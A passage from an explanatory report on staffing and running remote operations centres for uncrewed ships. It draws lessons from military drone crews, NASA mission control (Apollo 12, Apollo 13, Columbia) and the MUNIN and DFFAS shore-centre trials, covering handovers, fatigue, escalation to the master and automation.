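Many other people watch the video from elsewhere, including analysts at intelligence centres around the world, who work out what it shows and report to the troops who need to know. An air operations centre decides where the aircraft goes, and a wing operations centre makes sure that a crew is available and the weather is suitable. Clausen describes them all as joining the crew from their own locations.

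Downs (2011), in *In Pursuit of 21st Century Distributed Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance Operations*, examined whether flight crews and analysts worked as one team. Downs, an Air Force intelligence officer, had directed operations at an analysts' squadron in California. Flight crews and analysts rarely planned a mission together, did not review it together afterwards, and usually did not know one another, although senior leaders had expected a good network to make them a virtual crew. They trained at different bases under different commands, with separate manuals. They communicated by typed chat because most had no two-way voice link.

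Chat is quick and leaves a record, but it gives little sense of how certain the writer is. In February 2010, analysts watching a convoy in Afghanistan reported seeing "adolescents". The flight crew passed this on as "teenagers", which the troops on the ground took to mean men of military age. The analysts could not hear the crew's radio, so they did not know the meaning had changed. Twenty-three civilians died as a result of the mistake. The general who investigated found that the two groups had no common definition of an adolescent, and concluded that the analysts might have prevented the mistake if they had been able to hear the radio.

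The Air Force already had closer teamwork on some of its crewed surveillance aircraft, where pilots and intelligence specialists fly together, belong to one crew and answer to one pilot in command. On another type, the RIVET JOINT, the two groups originally reported to separate wings and trained differently. The Air Force put them under one wing in 2001, and long-serving members told Downs that missions and cooperation had improved. These crews had shared an aircraft before the change too, so they also needed common training and procedures to become a team.

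After the 2010 investigation, the Air Force began testing voice links between flight crews and analysts. At one base, it also began bringing crews of a different drone, the Global Hawk, together with analysts to plan missions. A simpler remedy was to use liaison officers. During one operation in 2010, a member of the drone community worked at the analysts' base and translated their requests into terms the flight crew could act on immediately. The analysts' commander called this invaluable. Downs was arguing for closer integration and relied largely on interviews with officers, so the evidence for these remedies is weaker than the evidence of the problem.

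Shipping companies can avoid some of this by putting their teams in one room, as OMS Group has in Singapore. Teams in separate places, like the two that worked with ACUA Ocean's boat, need a voice channel and agreed words for what they see, especially if one team describes a picture to someone who cannot see it.

Having more people within reach can also make it less clear who decides. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes a Reaper crash that began with an electrical fault. The aircraft had enough power to return to its launch crew, but the pilot calculated its remaining flying time as if both generators had failed. While the pilot was still working through the checklist, a supervisor told the pilot to reset the generator, a step reserved for aircraft the crew has already judged it cannot recover. Investigators found that the instruction left people unsure what kind of failure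 they faced.

A company's managers can't physically reach a ship's master at sea, but in a centre ashore a manager can walk up to the desk. IMO therefore tells companies to preserve the master's overriding authority in their safety procedures for maritime autonomous surface ships. A company could usefully add a rule about who may speak to the operator during an emergency.

### What it takes to fill the seats

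Crews who fly drones from their home country avoid deployment abroad, but someone has to be at the controls day and night. A US defence planning document from 2005 described this as a strength, because fresh crews could replace tired ones and the length of a crew's duty would no longer limit how long an aircraft stayed up. That requires enough fresh crews to take over.

The Air Force was short of drone crews for years. In September 2019 it had 1,320 Reaper pilots for 1,652 funded positions, a gap of 20 per cent, and 919 sensor operators for 1,277 positions, a gap of 28 per cent. It had gained 412 pilots since August 2015, but the number of funded positions had grown by 484. GAO, which reported these figures, also found that the shortage had spread to training. The main training unit had filled only 58 per cent of its positions for sensor operator instructors. The unit had calculated how many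 instructors it needed for a 49-day course, although the course had grown to 83 days. In 2019 it cut about 15 per cent of the training to cope.

When experienced crew members left, squadrons had fewer people to fly missions and fewer to send as instructors. The remaining instructors had more work, which encouraged them to leave as well. The school then produced fewer replacements, which made the shortage worse.

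Crews described the effects to GAO in 14 group discussions at three bases. Their schedules changed every five to eight weeks, although the Air Force's target was every four to six months. In 12 of the groups, participants said it was hard to get enough sleep, and in 13 they said that shift work had harmed family or social life. People on the midnight shift had to choose between staying on their night schedule at weekends and being awake with their families. "I destroy my circadian rhythm to spend time with my kids," one said. The auditors warned that the 105 participants, who had volunteered or been recruited, cannot represent the whole force. Still, their complaints closely resembled those from discussions in 2014.

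Changing the shift schedule did little to reduce fatigue. *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System* (Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues, 2008) reports on 66 pilots and sensor operators in a squadron that had already changed to a slower rotation, working six days and resting for three. Their fatigue was essentially the same as a year before, and nearly half were sleepy enough during the day for it to affect their work and safety. Computer simulations of other schedules did not produce a better one. The researchers concluded that the squadron had too few people to allow proper recovery, whatever the shift schedule.

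Ten years later, Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford (2018) gave similar advice in *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels*, a study of 72 Reaper crew members in a unit that lacked the staff for its missions. Commanders there often waived the limits on consecutive flying hours. The study recommended shifts of 8 hours instead of 12, fewer hours a week and more staff. It also cited earlier research in which 26 per cent of full-time drone personnel reported high emotional exhaustion, compared with 14 per cent of those in the National Guard and Reserve.

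Shipping companies should not expect the same rates, because part of the strain comes from watching violence on the screen, which most groups also reported to the auditors. But long shifts, changing hours and understaffing could occur in any centre that never closes. Equinor needed 14 people to keep two seats filled for Valemon, and a shipowner who plans for half that number may have a staff that is always tired. When governments and owners set the minimum crew, IMO requires them to take fatigue and hours of rest into account for remote operators as well as for people on board.

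The shortage may since have ended. According to the record of recommendations for GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Air Force officials said in May 2024 that they had enough drone personnel because so many were staying, and enough instructors because fewer new crews needed training. The auditors have not confirmed that crews now sleep better, but the change suggests that people will make a career of this work.

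### Accidents at take-off, landing and handover

Estimates of how often people cause drone accidents vary widely. Aviation Today's *Input/Output* (2005) reported that a US defence study in 2003 had attributed 17 per cent of accidents to human error, while other studies had put the share between 34 and 51 per cent. An Air Force study of 221 military drone accidents from 1994 to 2003 found human factors in 133 of them, or 60 per cent. The estimates differ partly because researchers counted different things. If a broken part starts an accident and a poor display makes it worse, one study may class the accident as mechanical and another may include it among human factors.

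The Air Force's handbook gives a better idea of when Reaper crews get into trouble. At least six of its ten cases concern take-off, the climb immediately afterwards, or landing, although take-off and landing take up only a small part of a flight that may last most of a day. The handbook is a collection of lessons for students, so accident rates can't be calculated from it.

In one of the take-off accidents, a warning about the wing flaps appeared as the aircraft climbed, and the pilot stopped the engine by moving the fuel shut-off lever instead of the flap lever. The crew turned back but did not lower the landing gear, and the aircraft hit the runway, bounced back into the air twice and ended in the sea. These details match the U.S. Air Force's official report on an accident in April 2012. The investigators blamed the crew's actions and found that the operator's limited recent experience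 of launches had contributed substantially.

According to Air Education and Training Command's handbook of 12 June 2020, a warning now appears in the pilot's main display when someone moves the fuel lever out of its normal position. On 25 June, a Reaper from a training unit lost engine power just after take-off from Syracuse, New York, and crashed beyond the runway. *USAF MQ-9A Reaper Lever Confusion*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, treats the crash as another case of confused levers. If so, the warning alerted the crew to the mistake without preventing it. Moving the levers apart or making them feel different would address the cause, and would be much cheaper before a centre opens.

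Poor camera views contributed to accidents on approach. In one case, a pilot practising a landing without engine power could not find the runway through an infrared camera, let the aircraft get too low and slow, and hit the ground 900 feet short. In another, a similar camera gave the pilot almost no visual sense of height, and the aircraft struck power lines. A ship's night camera could similarly show a quay clearly but give no reliable impression of how fast the gap is closing, so the operator needs a measured distance beside the picture.

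A handover contributed to another accident. A mission crew took over a Reaper flying at 8,500 feet, with the autopilot holding its height and speed. Their control station had a preset minimum altitude of 9,000 feet. When the pilot updated the heading for the aircraft to fly if it lost its link, the control station sent all its other presets too, and the aircraft started to climb towards 9,000 feet.

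The pilot noticed the climb and selected the landing configuration. This switched off the autopilot, including its stall protection, and fixed the aircraft's trim at its current nose-high angle. Engine power fell to match the throttle position, and the pilot then closed the throttle completely. The aircraft stalled, spun and crashed. The investigators criticised the pilot for not correcting the preset before taking control, and for attending to it and other checklist steps instead of flying the aircraft. They also criticised the sensor operator for not reporting the stall warning promptly.

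The trouble started when an apparently unrelated command put the receiving station's stored settings into effect, and they did not match what the aircraft was doing. No equipment had failed. The same thing could happen at a remote centre if its console held yesterday's speed limit or an old route for a ship. Before accepting control, the operator needs to see the ship's values alongside the console's and resolve any difference. Saying "you have control" and "I have control" over the phone would not reveal a mismatch.

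### Landing without a pilot at the runway

Automatic landing can work around the satellite delay by replacing direct control with supervisory control. Sensors on the aircraft measure its height and position, an onboard computer makes the small corrections, and the remote pilot only has to call off the landing if something looks wrong.

By 2009, the US Army's Sky Warrior, a version of the Predator, and its smaller Shadow both took off and landed automatically. This made the Army less dependent on pilots' landing skills, but Route Fifty reported that the Army still kept the drones' controllers in the war zone.

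Combining automatic landing with a satellite link can let the mission crew control the flight from beginning to end. The airfield no longer needs pilots, although it still needs people to fuel, inspect and repair the aircraft. This also removes the two handovers between continents, where the two crews' settings might not match.

Without a launch crew at the runway, it is harder to recover when the automation fails. A local crew can take over on a fast link, but a distant pilot has to recognise the problem while the aircraft is still high enough for a delayed command to work. Pilots who no longer land aircraft themselves also lose practice, and limited recent experience had already contributed to the 2012 accident. An air force that removes its forward crews therefore has to decide at what height the distant pilot should abandon an automatic landing, and which airfields have someone nearby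 who can help.

### A team that boards for the port approach

For ships, the equivalent of the launch and recovery crew is a team that boards for the port approach. The European research project MUNIN, unrelated to Aker BP's platform of the same name, proposed such a team. The remote centre would supervise the open-sea passage, and the team on the bridge would handle the traffic, the narrow channel and the quay, where delay matters most.

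Ports already send pilots out to ships, so the idea is more familiar in shipping than it was in aviation. But a harbour pilot joins a crew who have been sailing the ship for days and can say that the engine is slow to respond or the bow thruster is unreliable. A team boarding an uncrewed ship would have to get this information from the centre, and would need time to try the controls before the channel narrowed.

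A boarding team would also have to climb from a small boat onto a moving ship with nobody on deck to help, whereas a drone's launch crew stays on the ground. In bad weather the ship might have to wait outside the port. A control station on shore near the harbour, with a direct radio link to the ship, would be closer to the drone arrangement and would avoid the climb. Its operators would still lack the feel of the ship and could not handle a mooring line or look over the side.

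The cost of a boarding team depends on the route. One team could serve many ships calling at the same port, just as one launch crew serves many aircraft. A ship that spends two weeks at sea would need people for a few hours at each end. On a crossing as short as the Oslofjord, the team would barely leave *Marit* before boarding it again, and the owner might as well employ a permanent crew. Automatic docking could eventually make the boarding team unnecessary, as automatic landing does away with the forward pilots. Until then, a boarding team lets an owner automate the long, simple part of a voyage.

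### IMO's rules for handing over a ship

The IMO's MASS Code sets conditions for transferring control, regardless of who takes over or where they are. Control must be possible from only one location at a time, and both the centre and the ship must clearly show which location has it. The ship must not go out of control during the transfer. It must be possible to transfer operation safely if the centre or one of its control stations fails.

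The rule of one location has to apply to each function separately, because the Code also allows people on board and ashore to share a watch. An engineer ashore could control the engines while an officer on the bridge steers. The display would then have to show the control location for each function, because a single light marked "remote" would be misleading.

The Code also requires that the ship and the control stations be able to transfer and synchronise all necessary information. This at least partly addresses the problem of the Reaper with the wrong minimum altitude. Synchronising the data would not help if both sides copied the old setting, and the Code does not describe a check for operators to make before accepting control. A company can add that check to its own procedures and rehearse it.

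Command can change hands as well as control. Several masters may be responsible for a ship during one voyage, but only one at a time. If anyone is on board, the master has to be there too. Unlike a drone crew, a boarding team therefore has to include someone qualified as a master, who takes over command from the centre as soon as the team steps onto the ship. Command goes back ashore when the ship leaves port and the team climbs down.

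The Code requires that new masters also have time to build situational awareness, but its paragraph on changes of command mentions only transfers to, within or between centres. It leaves out the transfer from a centre to a ship, which a boarding team would make as the ship approaches a port. Governments could close this gap when they approve a ship's operating plan, for example by setting a minimum distance from the channel for boarding and a minimum time on the bridge before the team takes command.

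IMO requires people on board and remote operators to train together for emergencies and system failures. The drone crews and analysts Downs studied worked together every day but did not train together. A boarding team that serves ships from several companies would have to practise with each company's centre and deal with different consoles, procedures and operators on almost every call.

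## Operators and engineers: mission control and its copy for ships

The drone crews and analysts in Downs's study rarely met, trained apart and mostly communicated by typed chat. In the 1960s, NASA also had to combine operators and specialists, but it put them in neighbouring rooms, connected them by voice and made them rehearse each mission together. MUNIN, the European project that proposed a boarding team for uncrewed ships, later planned a shore centre with a similar division of work and tested it in a simulator.

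### The rooms of mission control

Each flight controller in Houston looks after one part of a flight. Kranz, who was a flight director, and Covington describe the arrangement for the Moon landings in *Flight Control in the Apollo Program*. One controller monitored a spacecraft's electrical, environmental and communications systems, and another monitored its guidance, control and propulsion. A separate team followed the trajectory and planned changes to it.

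The flight director leads the controllers and makes the final decision. According to NASA's *Artemis I Mission Control at a Glance*, the flight director is responsible for all commands and troubleshooting from the ignition of the boosters until the recovery team takes over after splashdown. Discover's *How To Be a NASA Mission Controller* explains that only one person in the room, the capsule communicator or capcom, may speak to the astronauts. A similar rule might have stopped the supervisor who told a Reaper pilot to reset the generator halfway through a checklist.

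Specialists in back rooms, who each know one system in more detail, support the controllers. NASA's *Mission Control, Houston* (2015) lists about 20 controllers in the front room for a space shuttle flight and about a dozen for the space station, with dozens more experts in the back rooms. Controllers and specialists talk over headsets, and a controller often follows several conversations at once. Seymour Liebergot, who did this during Apollo, told *Discover* that 20 years of it had left him with a constant ringing in his left ear.

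During NASA's first two crewed programmes, Mercury and Gemini, teams at distant tracking stations handled some tasks fairly independently. By Apollo, two data lines connected each station to Houston, and NASA moved flight control there. Each line carried 2.4 kilobits a second, very little by today's standards but enough for the measurements the controllers needed.

Another group of engineers works in the mission evaluation room. Arabian's *Action on Mission Evaluation and Flight Anomalies* describes how NASA staffed it during Apollo with its own people and engineers from the contractors. Many had followed one system from first design through testing, so they knew its limits. They received the same data as the controllers and heard the radio traffic with the crew. The contractors kept similar teams at their factories to run tests on request.

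A flight controller has to know how to operate a system and what to do if it fails, while an evaluation engineer is more likely to know why a part is behaving oddly and whether it will get worse. NASA still keeps the two jobs apart. For Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in 2026, the controllers sent the commands, and engineers from NASA, Lockheed Martin, the European Space Agency and Airbus staffed 24 consoles in the evaluation room. Each console usually had two engineers, and the engineers worked in three shifts. More than 300 people worked in the room, according to Rice University's *Artemis II engineer shares stories from space at Rice’s Ion*.

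No shipowner could pay 300 engineers to watch one ship. For a ship in the middle of an ocean, a Mars rover is a closer match than Apollo. A radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so the team on Earth sends a rover its commands in batches. Scientists choose what to examine, engineers check that the rover has enough power and time, and drivers write the commands and test them on a computer. Nobody has to react within seconds, so the team has time to discuss its plan. People ashore have much less time when a ship is approaching a port, and the Apollo arrangement is a more useful model there.

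### Two minutes on Apollo 12

Apollo 12 lifted off on 14 November 1969, and lightning struck the spacecraft 36.5 seconds later. All three fuel cells, which supplied its electricity, disconnected from the main circuits. Two batteries meant for the return to Earth had to carry the load. The voltage fell so low that the unit preparing most of the electrical measurements for transmission switched itself off, as designed.

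At the same moment, Houston lost its telemetry, the stream of measurements from the spacecraft. Kranz and Covington write that the controllers at first thought the rocket's exhaust was blocking the radio signal, but dropped this theory when the crew reported warning lights. At 52 seconds the crew reported losing the platform, a device that tracks which way the spacecraft is pointing.

The signal returned at 60 seconds, but there was still little information about the electrical system. John Aaron, the controller responsible for that system, asked the crew to switch to the backup measuring unit. They did so at 98 seconds, and all the telemetry came back. Aaron could now see that the fuel cells had disconnected, and asked the crew to reset them. Two were working again at 144 seconds and the third at 171 seconds.

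Aaron asked for better data before asking for a repair. Getting the data took 38 seconds, a long time during a launch, but the rocket was still flying normally on its own guidance. Kranz and Covington credit planning and training for the quick recovery. Experience also helped. Aaron later said he recognised the strange readings from a ground test he had watched about a year earlier.

After the recovery, nobody at a console could tell whether the lightning had damaged the platform. A support team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recreated the conditions in a test, and Arabian reports that the evaluation team quickly learned how the discharge had made the platform lose its reference. Apollo 12 went on to land on the Moon.

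### Decisions made before the flight

NASA tried to settle as many decisions as possible before launch by writing flight mission rules, which set out what to do if something failed. Crew safety took priority over everything else. Keyser (1974), in *Apollo Experience Report*, defines the rules as agreements among managers, astronauts, flight controllers, programme offices and the companies that built the vehicle. Headquarters set the general policy, the flight director and staff wrote guidelines for the mission, and each controller then drafted specific rules for failures in one system.

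Under one guideline for the lunar module's descent to the Moon, the crew should turn back if an important system failed in the first five minutes after the engine lit, when the descent stage still had enough fuel to climb back to orbit. After that, it was usually safer to land. The crew could take off again two hours later, which gave the engineers time to study the fault. The crew would then fly a normal ascent, which they had practised more than any emergency procedure. Similarly, a ship that loses one of two engines in a narrow channel may be safer going on to the berth than trying to turn round.

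Specific rules could take months to settle. Before Apollo 11, planners found that the lunar module would lose telemetry and tracking between 50,000 and 20,000 feet if it landed too far from the centre of the Moon's near side. The contractors proposed changes to the hardware, the software and how the crew flew the module. The programme office refused to change the spacecraft because of the weight, cost and delay. The astronauts thought voice contact was enough, but the controllers insisted on continuous data and wanted the crew to turn the module so that its antenna pointed better.

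The astronauts eventually agreed to turn the module if necessary. Simulations then persuaded both sides that the controllers could manage without continuous data, as long as they had enough to decide at each point whether to continue. Under the final rule, the crew would abort if all telemetry was lost early in the powered descent, but would land if it was lost in the last stretch before touchdown.

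These decisions on whether to continue were called GO/NO-GO points. At each one, the team checked the vehicle and the crew against a list and either committed to the next phase or chose another plan. A ship could have such points before it enters a strait or a port approach, with a list covering the engines, the sensors and the link to shore. The owner would also need to decide where the ship can wait if the result is NO-GO.

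Simulations began two to three months before a launch, and Keyser says they often exposed rules nobody could follow because the data arrived too late. They also revealed gaps in the controllers' preparation. In a practice session shortly before Apollo 11, Steve Bales, a guidance controller, called an abort over a computer alarm that did not require one. Kranz then had the guidance team work out the right response to every such alarm. About five minutes into the real descent, a similar alarm appeared. According to *This Is Mission Control*, the 27-year-old Bales had to decide immediately whether to abort. Jack Garman, a back-room specialist, had a handwritten list of alarms and knew that this one was acceptable if it did not keep recurring. Bales told Kranz to continue.

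Keyser estimates that the rules and plans already covered about 80 per cent of the problems that occurred in flight during Apollo. This figure includes small problems as well as large ones, so NASA may not have foreseen 80 per cent of the dangerous ones. Controllers used the same kind of reasoning to solve the problems that the rules and plans did not cover, but they could not test their answers first.

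The controllers wrote their own handbook of the spacecraft's systems from the manufacturers' drawings, and Kranz and Covington count this among the most successful ways of learning how the hardware worked. In an interview, Kranz (1999) recalled that the astronauts' office guarded its checklists and flight plans jealously until one astronaut made sure that the controllers had exactly the same procedures as the crew. A remote operations centre and a boarding team from another company could easily end up with different checklists for the same ship.

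### Apollo 13: engineers as part of the team

On 13 April 1970, an oxygen tank burst in Apollo 13's service module, about 320,000 kilometres from Earth. So many readings changed at once on Liebergot's electrical and environmental console that the controllers first suspected faulty instruments. About 15 minutes later, the commander, James Lovell, saw gas escaping into space. The spacecraft was losing its oxygen, which the fuel cells needed to make electricity and water.

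The controllers moved the three astronauts into the lunar module, which had to keep them alive for almost four days, although NASA had built it to support two people for about two days. No flight rule covered the whole situation, but after a simulated failure during training for Apollo 10, controllers had drafted procedures for using the module as a lifeboat.

From then on, NASA divided the work as it had rehearsed. Controllers on shift kept the spacecraft going. Kranz took his team off the normal rotation to plan the return, and Aaron worked out how to restart the command module on the little battery power it had left. Astronauts on the ground tried the new checklist in a simulator before the capcom read it to the crew.

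Carbon dioxide became a danger because the lunar module had too few canisters to remove it from the air. The command module had spare canisters, but they were square and the lunar module's fittings were round. Engineers led by Ed Smylie designed an adapter from items on board, including plastic bags, cardboard, suit hoses and tape. They tested it in Houston, and the crew built a copy from spoken instructions. The crew landed safely on 17 April.

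The controllers and engineers had several advantages. Soon after Lovell reported the escaping gas, they all understood that the crew's lives were at stake. Nobody had to persuade a manager that the problem was real, and an engineer with a solution could get it to the flight director within hours. But even the engineers who had designed the hardware did not know everything about it. The accident happened because engineers had raised the voltage of the launch pad's equipment without anyone making sure that small switches inside the tank could withstand it, and the switches failed during a test before the flight.

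### Columbia: three requests for pictures

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, but the footage did not show the damage clearly. They wanted the US Department of Defense to photograph the wing in orbit. In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified three separate requests, none of which produced a picture.

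The engineer in charge of reviewing the launch film asked a shuttle manager in Florida for pictures. A manager at the contractor United Space Alliance telephoned a manager in Houston to request them too, and Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team assessing the debris, emailed a manager in his own engineering department. Two of the managers who heard these requests approached defence officials. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, then asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures. Her enquiries did not reach the engineers who wanted them, and she found nobody with such a requirement, so NASA withdrew the request.

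The Board considered it important that Rocha's request went up through the engineering department, outside the chain that led from the evaluation room to the mission's managers. The managers therefore saw it as something the engineers would like to have, although the flight needed it. Rocha wrote a second email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but never sent it.

On 24 January, the debris team presented its analysis to the evaluation room. The team had found no threat to the flight, but it had little data and many uncertainties. The manager of the evaluation room gave the mission's managers a short spoken summary that left out most of the uncertainties. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Board later judged that if NASA had understood the damage early enough, a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible.

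On Apollo 12 and 13, warning lights and changing readings revealed the fault, so everyone started from the same evidence. Columbia's controllers had no alarm. The engineers only suspected a problem and needed a picture to check, but the managers in effect asked them to prove the danger before helping them investigate it.

This could easily happen at a shipping company. Suppose an engineer ashore is uneasy about a slight change in a ship's vibration, although every reading is within its limits, and wants the ship to slow down for an hour while someone compares the data. Slowing down would delay the cargo, and the engineer might not be able to say what is wrong. The company therefore has to decide beforehand who can approve such a request and how quickly they must answer. Anyone who refuses should have to speak to the engineer first.

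Arabian notes that even during Apollo, the evaluation team's manager went through the head of the spacecraft programme to reach the flight director. That step adds a broader view of the risks, but also another person who can lose or soften the message.

### MUNIN's shore centre

MUNIN ran from 2012 to 2015 and studied a dry bulk carrier that would cross oceans with nobody on board. Its shore centre would have four kinds of staff. Operators with a navigator's training would each watch six ships. A supervisor would share out the work and call for help. An engineer would advise on machinery. A captain would head the centre, take legal responsibility for the ships and make the final decisions.

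The operator's screens showed a dashboard for each ship, with nine panels for subjects such as the voyage, the cargo and security. A green flag meant that all was well, yellow meant that something needed attention and red meant that the situation was critical. Jung and colleagues describe the intended routine, in which the operator spent ten minutes on each ship and checked all six in an hour. If a ship needed careful steering, the operator and the captain would go to a separate room and control it with a joystick.

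*Final Report* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) sets out the procedure for an engine fault. The operator acknowledged the alarm and called for help through the supervisor. The engineer then analysed the fault, planned the maintenance and advised the captain. The captain decided, and the operator carried out the decision.

The work in MUNIN is quite different from that in mission control, although the job titles suggest a small version of it, with the captain as flight director and the engineer as a one-person evaluation room. A flight controller watches one or two groups of systems on one spacecraft, while a MUNIN operator watches every system on six ships and has no back room to call on. A flight director listens to the controllers throughout a shift, whereas MUNIN's captain joined only when the supervisor called.

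### The simulator trial

Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015), in *From desk to field*, tested the arrangement over two days with four master mariners and one ship's engineer, who had between 3 and about 18 years of experience at sea. Each mariner played the operator in at least one scenario and the captain in another, while a member of the project played the supervisor. The participants had about two hours of introduction, including a lecture on the centre, and roughly an hour of individual practice.

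The trial had five scenarios. Two involved engine faults, one in an injection pump and the other an overflow of water. The other three involved a ship that failed to give way, heavy weather that the automatic route planning could not handle, and a channel that the captain had to steer through before handing the ship to a boarding team. The participants thought aloud, and the researchers filmed and interviewed them.

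When the engine failed, the operators soon realised they lacked the knowledge to deal with it and asked for the engineer, as their instructions required. In the collision scenario, the operator was a trained navigator and believed he could solve the problem alone. No rule specified when he had to call the captain, and he admitted afterwards that he "called the captain late".

The captain then had to make the final decision without having followed the situation. He could learn about it only from the operator and the shared screens, and doing so took up more of the remaining time. Man and colleagues call the captain the "weakest and most vulnerable link" in the team's shared understanding of the situation.

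A late call to the captain can leave a ship little time to turn. The project team hoped that an operator could take control in time when another ship was, for example, 4 nautical miles away. Two ships that far apart, approaching head-on at 12 knots each, close at 24 knots and meet in ten minutes. If the operator spends five of those minutes trying to solve the problem and the captain needs three to understand it, a large ship has two minutes left to turn.

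Shipping already has a remedy in the captain's standing orders, which commonly tell the officer on watch to call the captain if another ship will pass within a certain distance or if visibility drops. Much like flight rules, these orders spare the officer from judging whether a problem is serious enough to wake the captain. A shore centre could also have the computer call the captain, so that the captain starts following the situation before the operator is in difficulty.

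Calling the captain earlier solves only part of the problem. A captain responsible for five operators with six ships each cannot follow all 30 ships the way a flight director follows one spacecraft. The centre could instead let the operator decide when time is short and leave slower decisions to the captain. This would give operators more authority than MUNIN planned, and it has implications for the master's legal position.

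The participants also had trouble with the alarms and missed the sound and movement of a real ship. One said, "the system creates panic." Some of these problems came from the prototype, which had technical faults and partly unfinished software. The researchers also acknowledged that the training was short and that there were few participants and scenarios. Their schedule lists one team for each scenario, so the difference between prompt and late calls rests on two engine faults and one collision. These cases are a plausible warning about how people behave, but they cannot show how often people would behave that way.

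MUNIN's own publications drew different conclusions from the project's tests. MacKinnon and colleagues reported that the trials with the shore centre had mostly succeeded and that they remained confident in the displays. They used questionnaires, interviews and scenarios, including a later session with several events at once. They wrote that the tests had "not declined" the project's hypotheses, which is weak support with so few participants. The joystick system failed its test, mainly because the operators lacked time to learn how the ship handled.

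Man and colleagues concluded that a shore centre should not imitate a ship's bridge. MUNIN had moved the bridge's instruments, alarm limits and chain of command ashore. A captain called to the bridge can see another ship nearby at once, but people ashore have to start from the screen, so they need earlier warnings and a display of how the situation is developing. The researchers also questioned whether the operator and captain should be separate roles.

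Mission control offers some support for this conclusion. NASA arranged its consoles around the information that people on the ground could receive and the questions they had to answer, rather than laying them out like a spacecraft's cockpit.

### Later centres for ships

Later projects have changed both the rooms and the roles. The largest early example is DFFAS (Designing the Future of Full Autonomous Ship), a Japanese project involving 30 companies, including the shipping company NYK. NYK (2021) announced in September 2021 the completion of a fleet operation centre at Makuhari, east of Tokyo.

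The Makuhari centre has two blocks. In the integrated display block, staff gather and analyse information from the ship, including early signs of engine trouble. The emergency response block has the controls for steering the ship from land. MUNIN also separated watching from steering, but DFFAS made engine monitoring part of the normal watch instead of leaving the engineer to wait for a call.

The software on DFFAS also helps decide when people should become involved. It compares the ship's position on its route, the health of its equipment and the surrounding conditions with the limits set for the voyage, and assigns one of four states. In the normal state, the ship sails without the operator's involvement. In active monitoring, the operator checks what the ship is doing. In remote fallback, the operator takes over from the centre, and in independent fallback, the ship's own machinery brings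 it to a condition of minimum risk. According to Jung and colleagues, the master approves changes from one state to another.

This deals with part of what went wrong in MUNIN's collision scenario, because the operator does not have to decide alone whether a situation is serious enough to involve the master. But it works only if the software detects a change in the ship's state, and a suspicion like the one about Columbia's wing would not change that state. Somebody also has to be able to call the master when the software does not.

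In February and March 2022, DFFAS tested its system on the container ship *Suzaku* during a round trip of about 790 kilometres through busy waters between Tokyo and the port of Tsu-Matsusaka. NYK (2022) reports that the ship navigated autonomously for 97.4 per cent of the outward voyage and 99.7 per cent of the return. These are good results for the automation, but they are weak evidence of how well the centre works, because its staff are tested mainly when the ship is not navigating autonomously, and a single round trip included little such time.

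In Belgium, the company Seafar uses a more direct arrangement for inland vessels. Captains steer from control stations centred on the view from the ship's cameras, with support from a traffic control position. Under Seafar's "four eyes" principle, two captains check each other's control of a vessel. This avoids having a captain take over without knowing the situation, but it requires more staff. In trials in 2020, Seafar also kept a technical superintendent on board a barge that had no other crew. The superintendent acted only on instructions from the skipper ashore, much as a field operator on a platform works for the control room.

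Kongsberg, a ship equipment maker, published a concept in 2021 that puts fleet monitoring on an upper floor and remote control stations below. Fleet managers upstairs assign ships to individual operators downstairs. A 2016 Rolls-Royce concept video gave the engineer a larger part. In it, an engineer listens to recordings of a ship's engine, and the team discusses a fault around a shared table. Both were visions of the future, and neither tested whether staff would call each other in time.

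The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) has since proposed five roles for a remote operations centre: a navigator, an engineer and a system administrator for the daily work, and a senior navigator and a senior engineer in management. MUNIN had made the engineer a consultant to the captain. A senior engineer in management has a better chance than a consultant of getting a doubtful reading taken seriously, but IMO requires one responsible master, who still makes the final decision.

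The system administrator has no obvious equivalent on an ordinary ship's bridge. The role resembles that of NASA's ground control officer, who looks after the systems in mission control and the communications with the spacecraft. A centre needs an administrator on shift because a frozen display ashore can be as dangerous as a broken radar at sea, and a navigator should not have to repair the display during a manoeuvre.

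None of these proposals fully replaces the evaluation room, whose engineers helped design the hardware. A licensed ship's engineer knows how to run and repair an engine, but may not know why its control software behaves as it does. The manufacturer's experts do, but they probably work office hours. A shipowner could copy NASA's arrangement with its contractors on a small scale, by paying the makers of the most important equipment to keep someone on call and inviting them to the exercises. This would be cheaper for a fleet of sister ships, because one expert could cover all of them.

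Japan's second centre, completed in July 2024, happens to bring some of these people closer because it is in Nishinomiya, at the headquarters of Furuno Electric, which makes radar and other navigation equipment. The Nippon Foundation's *Fleet Operation Center Completed to Provide Remote Navigation Support* describes it as a centre for several ships at once. The foundation, which funds the programme, had learned from the first trials that one fixed centre for one ship was not enough. A disaster could put the centre out of action, and voyages lasting months would need a more efficient way of working.

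The Nippon Foundation (2025) therefore added a mobile centre in a cargo trailer, which a truck can tow to a safe place. By April 2026, the programme planned to use the permanent and mobile centres to support two container ships, a vessel that carries trucks and trailers, and a ferry serving remote islands (NYK, 2026). Because the four ships differ in design and route, the staff will need to know four sets of equipment. A crew that moves into the trailer after an earthquake will also have to reach the engineers at Furuno by phone, and the phones may not be working.

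## Alarms, long quiet watches and taking back control

During its trial in 2022, the container ship *Suzaku* sailed almost entirely under its own automation. An operator ashore who supervises such a ship has little to do for most of a watch, which is poor preparation for taking over when the automation meets something it cannot handle. The operator may then have only a few minutes to understand the situation and steer the ship out of it.

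### What automation leaves for people to do

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Engineers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they can only automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operators keep the rest, including the hardest work, and also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

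Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has only monitored a plant may perform like a novice when taking back control. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong and the task is harder than usual.

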